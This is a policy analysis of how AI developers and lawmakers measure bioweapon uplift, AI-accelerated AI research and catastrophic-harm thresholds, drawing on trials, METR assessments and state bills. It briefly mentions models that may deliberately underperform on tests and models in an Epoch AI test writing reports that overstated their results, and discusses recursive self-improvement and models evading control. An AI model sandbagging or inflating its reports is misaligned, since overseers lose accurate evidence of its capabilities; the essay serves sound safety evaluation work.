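The right comparison changes as older models become freely available. Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with internet search alone, and each new model raises the success rate by a quarter. After six releases the rate is 19%, nearly four times the original rate. The fourth release would cross a threshold set at double the rate with internet search alone, but no release would cross one set at double the previous model's rate.

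Measured uplift depends on what the comparison group uses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's results on a virology task, with uplift ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 nearly doubled performance compared with people without a model, but the ratio would have been only about 1.08 if the comparison group had used Opus 4.

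If uplift is measured against the tools available today, the baseline moves as those tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem. Fixing the baseline at a particular year avoids it, but the Forum thinks a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long term. A comparison with 2021 measures how much AI has changed the danger overall, whereas a comparison with today's tools measures how much one release adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another does little to stop them. But society may need to respond to the overall change even when no single release adds much.

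Google uses both comparisons at different stages. To decide whether a model has reached the threshold, it compares the model with a world without generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. According to Google, the added risk is probably low if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. A model that raises success from 5% to 19% could therefore reach the threshold and still be acceptable to release with weaker safeguards, because a rival's poorly protected model already raises it to 18%. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful company's safeguards would determine how much risk the others accept.

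A fixed baseline is also hard to reproduce. Nobody in 2026 can search the internet of 2021, and most volunteers have already learned things from chatbots. Researchers can block AI tools during a trial, but that gives volunteers today's internet without AI, which is closer to Google's baseline than to OpenAI's.

### Trials of written plans

In Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, some with a model and some without. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the group with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the group without a model, a statistically significant difference. The ratios were 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, neither significant. Their review omits the number of participants in this trial.

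Anthropic's threshold at the time required a model to "significantly assist" people with basic science backgrounds, which gives no ratio to compare with Opus 4's 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest five, twice Opus 4's result, as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers. Even so, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's planning trials contributed to the stricter safety designation it gave Opus 4.

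A higher score for a written plan doesn't translate directly into a higher chance of a successful attack. Increases from 20 to 50 and from 36 to 90 out of 100 both give a ratio of 2.5, but the plan that scores 90 is probably far more dangerous than the one that scores 50. Even a very good plan can contain one mistake that ruins it. The participants also didn't have to carry out their plans, so the trial could not measure whether they had the skill, money or patience to do so.

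Results from such trials also vary considerably, even for the same model. Anthropic reported an uplift ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and called it significant. When the company later used that model as a comparison in the Opus 4 trial, the ratio was 1.5 and not significant. The difference must come from the participants, the scoring, the test conditions or chance.

"Significant" means something different in statistics than in a safety framework. A statistically significant result would rarely occur by chance alone, however small the effect. An improvement of 5% could be significant in a trial with thousands of people, while a doubling could easily fail to be significant in a trial with 20. The ratio of 1.7 for Sonnet 4 may therefore reflect a real and worrying effect that the trial was too small to confirm.

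Other planning trials found less uplift. OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to creating biological threats, with 25 in each condition, and found a ratio of 1.15. A study of 15 teams planning attacks found a ratio of 0.94, meaning that teams with a model did slightly worse. Neither result was statistically significant. Of the nine evaluations in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, four had no reported sample size and only OpenAI's had public data.

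### Trials on a screen

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people without science backgrounds answered mostly multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between problems with access to AI models and problems with access to only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, either with AI or with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for some of them. Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025.

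Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest rise the study reports on any single test is about fourfold, so the overall figure may be a ratio of odds rather than of accuracies. The effect is large either way, but if it is a ratio of odds, someone who would answer 20% of the questions correctly alone would answer about 51% correctly with a model, or about two and a half times as many.

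The novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes that comparison less fair. Some participants also found test questions posted online, and everyone knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried.

Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards. This is useful evidence about real attackers, who would face the same safeguards unless they found a way around them. But participants did the tasks entirely on a screen, whereas an attacker would eventually have to work with physical materials.

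### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether models help novices do physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff assessing the work did not know which group had produced it.

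The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives no evidence that models helped people finish, but it doesn't rule out that they more than doubled the success rate.

The same counts give a clearer result when uplift is measured as an absolute difference. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for that difference is about −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial would therefore be fairly good evidence that the models fell short if "significant uplift" meant a rise of ten percentage points, but inconclusive if it meant a doubling.

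Models seemed to help more with individual tasks. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. This rise of 13.5 points, or about a quarter, narrowly missed statistical significance, but the difference was larger and significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

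Because few participants completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five in a statistical model. On a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI assistance makes success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. They conclude that the benefit was probably modest and that an effect above 2.6-fold was unlikely. A doubling would still be consistent with these results, but Vaccaro and colleagues' fivefold effect would be unlikely.

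The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rate observed without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The forecasters' errors also matter for the frameworks, because a company that lets experts judge what is "significant" relies on them to make similar predictions.

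Real attackers might do better than these volunteers, who had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study outside it, whereas Anthropic's 2025 threshold assumed up to a year. Many participants also used the models poorly, and neither group rated any single model as more helpful than YouTube. But attackers might do worse, because they would have to find a place to work, obtain supplies, avoid detection and combine the tasks into one project. In the trial, the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, participants did the tasks separately, and nobody had to avoid detection.

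About half of the trial's participants came from biological sciences, a third from other technical fields, and the rest mostly from the humanities. They were mainly undergraduates, so they roughly match the novices in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. The trial provides little evidence about the well-resourced teams and experts in the higher thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund the trial, and each had one representative on its advisory board, which approved publication. Funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance. Those precautions make the Forum's role less of a concern, although AI companies had an interest in a reassuring result.

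### Would newer models help more?

The two main explanations for the laboratory result are that novices lacked hands-on skills no chatbot could give them, or that the models gave them bad advice. Better models could help considerably if the problem was bad advice, but might not help much if it was a lack of hands-on skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence of bad advice in the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one task that began with choices on a computer before any laboratory work. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with making one of these choices correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their final attempts and found that only 29 had made all the choices correctly. Of those 29, 12 (41%) went on to succeed, whereas 12 out of 56 would be 21%.

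Hands-on work was therefore less of an obstacle than it first seemed, at least for that task. The reanalysis can't show how many of the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

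*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that relying on lab inexperience is a weak security strategy. Its argument rests on the professional experience of SecureBio's scientists, so it is better support for caution than for any particular estimate of uplift.

No published trial seems to have tested novices using 2026 models in a laboratory. The estimate of 1.42 therefore applies to models more than a year old, and a developer deciding today whether to release a model has no comparable figure for it.

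### A proposal for a standard measure

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure uplift in a uniform way. They define the uplift ratio as

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of one means the model makes no difference. Each study would have at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Without the model-alone condition, researchers can't tell whether people and the model achieved something together or the people just copied the model's answer.

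That condition matters because people often use models badly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outperformed novices who were using them. A trial of assisted novices would then underestimate what an attacker could achieve by handing the task to the model. As models become better at working alone, the gap between their performance and that of assisted novices may be the part of the risk that an ordinary uplift trial misses.

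If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, one person's luck could produce it, for example if none of ten people succeed without the model and one of ten succeeds with it. This result would not be surprising on a task as hard as the laboratory trial's.

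They also put avoiding missed dangers ahead of avoiding false alarms, the reverse of most research, because a missed danger could do far more harm here. They recommend trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. To prove safety, researchers would have to show that the effect lies within limits chosen in advance. Finding no significant difference would not be enough.

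The smallest effect of concern determines how many people a trial needs. If 5% of people succeed without the model, the standard formula requires about 77 people in each group to detect a fivefold rise to 25%, which is almost exactly the size of the laboratory trial. Detecting a doubling to 10% requires about 715 in each group. A fivefold threshold keeps trials small enough to be practical, but Vaccaro and colleagues offer it only as an example, and a model that triples the number of successful attackers would fall below it.

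Cost is therefore a serious objection. Participants in the laboratory trial spent about 22,000 paid hours in the lab in total. A trial large enough to detect a doubling would take roughly 210,000 hours, not counting staff and equipment.

Trials are also slow. New models from OpenAI and Anthropic came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory study, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores, running new human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. Researchers would need many comparable trials to work out how scores relate to uplift, but the existing trials used different tasks, and their reports often left out basic information.

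Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring how similar two tasks are and checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. But their procedure also involves measuring uplift on the target task, which researchers can't do for the most dangerous targets. They would have to check the method on milder pairs of tasks and assume it still works for the dangerous ones.

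The proposed standard for a valid substitute is also unsettled. The main text suggests that the safe task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. The appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a ratio allows comparisons between tasks with different units. This seems too optimistic, because doubling the score of a written plan and doubling the number of people who complete laboratory work are different achievements, even though the ratio is two in both cases. Researchers should report the two underlying figures along with the ratio, as the proposal also asks developers to do. Readers could then calculate whichever measure a threshold requires.

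### Benchmarks and red-teaming in place of trials

Because trials are slow and expensive, developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for the model. A developer can run a benchmark on every version of a model and compare the results directly, which would be impractical with an eight-week trial. Meta starts with benchmarks and moves on to uplift studies or expert red-teaming only if the model reaches certain scores.

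But a benchmark has no comparison group. It measures what the model knows or can do, so evaluators have to guess how much of that a novice could use. The laboratory trial suggests that this guess can be far too high. Zhang and colleagues note that by mid-2025 the best model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. In the trial, however, similar models produced no measurable increase in the number of novices who finished the core laboratory tasks. Benchmark questions usually come from experts who know the right terms and supply the relevant details, whereas novices may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer.

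Developers are making their tests more realistic. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and in another it carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on its own. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from published images may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. These tests are more informative about OpenAI's Critical threshold, which includes a model that works without human intervention, than about its High threshold, which concerns help to novices.

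In expert red-teaming, specialists can notice a subtle but important error that an automated test would miss, and they can follow up on an unexpected answer. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises usually end when harmful content appears, so they don't establish whether anyone could use it. The exercises also rarely measure what the same person could have found by searching the web. Experts can't easily judge how much a novice would have learned, because they already know the subject.

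A low benchmark score is more informative than a high one. If a model can't answer basic questions about a dangerous task, it probably can't help a novice much with it, provided it isn't deliberately underperforming. Meta designs its tests to confirm "the absence of risk" in this way. A high score shows only that the model might help. As models pass expert level on more tests, developers will have fewer low scores to rely on and will need human trials instead, but they will have the least time to run trials on the models that most need them.

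## When has AI sped up AI research enough to cross a line?

Measuring how much AI accelerates AI research has proved difficult, even though developers do this research every day and can watch how fast it goes. They have no such direct test for bioweapons, since they can't run a real attack to see how much a model helps. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from an outside assessment that the company had crossed it. Days later, Anthropic released its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and decided that the company had not crossed the threshold.

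These thresholds exist because AI could help build better AI, which could then help even more. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expects that it could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly.

### How three companies word the threshold

The OpenAI entries below come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with | Does it exclude speed gained from more chips or staff? |
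|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Its own staff | Does not arise |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI capabilities advance at double the rate | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help | Partly: automation must plausibly account for a substantial part |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | AI progress speeds up "substantially" through use of the model | "historical rates" | Not stated |
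| Google, automation level 1 | A model can do all the work of "any team" improving AI at Google, at similar cost | That team | Does not arise |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time, sustained for months | Progress in 2024 | Not stated |

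Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has revised it several times since. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026 it described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. It revised the threshold again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

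Google, by contrast, has removed its numerical example. Its first framework, in May 2024, gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of the lower level. The current version uses the word "substantially" instead.

### Replacing a researcher

Anthropic's 2025 threshold required a model to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Suppose a model does nine tenths of the work of ten junior researchers, and one person does the rest. The company now needs one junior researcher instead of ten, but the model hasn't fully automated anyone's job. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

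The current version sets a much higher bar, requiring that models be able to replace the entire research staff. It does at least specify a cost, but this means a model could cross the threshold without any change in what it can do. A model that could do all the work at eight times the cost of the staff would fall short, but it would cross the threshold if its price halved.

Google's phrase "any team of researchers" could mean at least one team or every team. The first reading could be met by a small group that makes training software run faster, where a computer can check each improvement. The second also includes teams that choose research directions. A model might reach the threshold under the first reading long before it does under the second.

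### Double the rate of progress

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which is together equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two normal years are equivalent to an 81-fold increase, so the rate has doubled if a single year brings that much.

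If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. But a company could also reach 81 by using 27 times as much compute while its algorithms improved at the usual rate, and AI would have contributed nothing unusual. Anthropic therefore adds the condition that the doubling is plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to things like chips or headcount, but it does not set a minimum share.

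It is difficult to separate gains from better algorithms from gains from more chips, because some methods work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, however, the new methods might be only 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the apparent gain depended on having more chips.

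The policy also leaves open how to measure "aggregate capabilities". Its example uses compute, but Anthropic tracks an index of benchmark scores. Gaining twice as many index points a year is equivalent to an 81-fold increase in compute only if each point always represents the same multiple of compute. Pretraining loss is another possible measure, but it omits capability gains from reinforcement learning.

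The past rate is uncertain too. The baseline is the fastest progress over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions", but Anthropic doesn't say when those contributions became significant. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had already sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Suppose an index rose by 8 points a year before reasoning models, 14 points a year after they arrived, and 24 points this year. Progress this year is 3 times as fast as in the earlier period but only 1.7 times as fast as in the later one. The later period fits Anthropic's wording better, unless AI was already contributing significantly to the research by then.

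Anthropic's July revision also ruled out measuring the speedup against the pace research would have had without AI. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so that progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools bring it back to the old rate. AI has doubled the pace by that measure, but the threshold isn't met because the overall pace hasn't risen. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a runaway loop, but it would also let a company come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the line.

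### A generation in a fifth of the time

OpenAI's Critical threshold gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time, which implies a baseline of 20 weeks. But OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 in December, 14 weeks later, and released it in April 2025, 31 weeks after the preview. A fifth of the time is about three weeks if measured to the announcement, or six if measured to the release. Measuring between the dates OpenAI finished training the two models would give another answer, but only OpenAI knows those dates.

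The framework also has no test for what makes an improvement "generational". The model has to cause the faster improvement, which in principle excludes speed gained by adding chips, but the framework has no method for measuring how much the model contributed. Requiring the speed to last several months is a sensible protection against one lucky release, but it means the company would confirm that the threshold had been crossed only after months of very fast progress.

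### Why much faster coding may barely speed up research

If coding takes up a share p of a researcher's work and becomes s times as fast, the work as a whole speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If coding is half the work and becomes ten times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, research would only be twice as fast, because the researcher would still have to do the other half.

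Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making researchers 1.8 times as fast then makes algorithmic progress about 1.35 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, algorithms account for only half of overall progress, so making coding ten times as fast raises the overall rate by about 17%.

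By the same reasoning, doubling researchers' productivity raises overall progress by about 21%. The two readings of Anthropic's February wording therefore differed greatly. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, then roughly ten because researchers use up the easy ideas. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, a relationship nobody has measured well.

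The amount of code a company produces is a different quantity from the speed of coding. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, agrees that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but calculates that it implies researchers were more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption seems doubtful, because when code takes almost no effort to write, people have less reason to keep it short or to skip experiments that probably won't work.

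### What Anthropic's 90% and 26% measure

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. This figure measures authorship, so it would be the same whether the company produced ten times as much code or the same amount as before. The engineers who direct and review the code may also be making almost all the important decisions about it.

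In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This estimate is closer to what the thresholds are about because it covers more than code. But people still supervised the work, and the estimate depends on how Anthropic's own models judged who was leading.

Claude's 26% share of the work does not determine how much the work sped up. If people got through as much as before and Claude's 26% came on top, total output would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times the old level. If Claude took over tasks that people would otherwise have done, output might not have risen at all. Output could also have risen to much more than 1.35 times the old level, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

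### From saturated benchmarks to staff surveys

Developers first tried to judge these thresholds with benchmarks. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, models scored near the maximum on all of Anthropic's AI research tests, according to a thread that wunan relayed on LessWrong. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the tests to rule the threshold out. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out its entry-level threshold now required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

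METR (2026), an outside tester, had the same problem in June when it gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended task.

Anthropic turned to surveying its staff, and for Opus 4.5 it asked 18 of the heaviest users of its coding tool. Their median estimate was that the model made them twice as productive, while the mean was over three times, so a few people must have given very high figures. None thought the model could fully do an entry-level researcher's job. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 people whether better tooling could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months,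 and reported that none thought so.

Even if Anthropic had picked the sixteen people at random, zero yes answers would be consistent with about 17% of the staff thinking the answer was yes. METR found that the survey in the February Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6, provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

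Anthropic also followed up with participants. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a private document that listed the survey questions and described this follow-up. Following up can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also bias the result if a company questions only the answers that would trigger its threshold.

The wording of a survey question matters even more when the answer is a number. A later survey put the gain from Claude Mythos at about fourfold, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. The overall gain is fourfold if respondents were thinking of all their work, but the formula above gives only 1.6-fold if they were thinking of coding and coding is half their work. By November, Cotra was reporting informal estimates from Anthropic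 staff of about twelvefold.

People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so that slowdown is weak evidence about today's models, but people may be no better at estimating AI's effect on their speed.

### Anthropic's acceleration by METR's estimate

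The most thorough attempt to measure acceleration directly took place inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

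The public estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Adding the latest unreleased models raised METR's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Someone with only public data could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first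 Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

Todd suggested earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large increase in training compute could have produced such a jump. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would fall short of a threshold that required AI alone to double progress, but Anthropic's threshold requires only that the total rate of progress doubles and that AI is plausibly a substantial cause.

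Anthropic had already been close to the line in the summer. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless with this much uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low,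 but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public judgements changed less. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model as well below the company's own researchers and its effect on research as in line with current trends. That description leaves open whether the trend itself had doubled. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had published its estimate only days before that decision. METR (2026) did think Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but that bears on the substitution test, not on acceleration.

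Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, seems to have the slightly better reading of the acceleration test. The test counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, and it requires only that AI's role be plausible. But the central estimate is slightly below two, the index covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and March 2024 to October 2025 may not be the right baseline. The policy also doesn't specify whether "the pace of AI progress" means Anthropic's progress or the whole field's.

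### Why other tests point in different directions

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

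Acceleration requires a change in the growth rate, so rapid growth alone does not show it. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and closer to four months since 2024. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as the trend since 2019, but only 1.1 times as fast as the trend since 2024. Both ratios are approximate because the tasks have changed since 2025.

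Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next depends largely on this kind of judgement.

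Epoch AI tested invention more directly in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to devise a training method that performed as well as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

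A company can still double its pace of research with models that are bad at coming up with ideas. People can supply the ideas while the models write the code, run the experiments and find the bugs, even if a model working alone would get almost nowhere. Epoch AI's test is therefore good evidence that the models it tested could not replace a whole research staff, but weak evidence of how much they speed up the staff's work. The time horizons come closer to measuring the engineering half of research, where models are strongest.

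The models and budgets differ as well. METR's assessment of Anthropic included unreleased models that outsiders can't test. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. An outside test with a budget of thousands of dollars may not show what a company gets from running the same model on a far larger scale.

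### What California would have to define

California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement would turn these measurement problems into legal ones. The Governor of California's summary defines the term as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January.

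Read literally, the definition would cover almost nothing that companies are known to do now. An engineer who chooses the computing budget and approves the final design has provided human input, even if a model did everything else. Anthropic's staff supervise the work that Claude leads, so the pace of progress there could double or quadruple without meeting the definition.

A looser definition could cover too much, since software has chosen training settings for years and developers routinely train models on synthetic data. A statute would need to specify which decisions a person must make, and perhaps how much time or information that person must have. Otherwise a company could comply by having one engineer approve thousands of changes a day.

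"Successor" also needs a definition. If California adopted the European Commission's rule that a company's further training never creates a new model, a model that retrained itself every week would never have a successor. If every update counted as a successor, the cap would cover even minor bug fixes.

The word "can" refers to ability, while the proposed cap covers "development and use". A model might be able to design its successor without having done so. Testing for the ability would bring back the problem of saturated benchmarks, but a rule triggered by actual use would take effect only after the loop had started.

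The state would then have to choose what to cap. A limit on the share of research that AI leads would require an agreed test for who led each task, and a company near the limit could relabel work as human-led. A limit on how fast research progresses would require an index of progress, a baseline period and access to unreleased models. If California had set that limit at twice the historical rate, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would not have settled whether Anthropic was over it.

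## How large must a harm be, and what counts as contributing to it?

Legislators worry about uplift and faster AI research mainly because either could end in disaster, so their laws also have to define a disaster. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or deployment of one, "will materially contribute to" a certain amount of harm. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses must exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

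- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The same words appear in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also treats the California and New York definitions as the same. A company operating in all three states therefore has one definition to interpret, but any gap in that definition exists in all three.

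### Fifty people or thousands

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring "thousands of people", or causing economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". If those phrases mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times the states' for people and 200 times theirs for money. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

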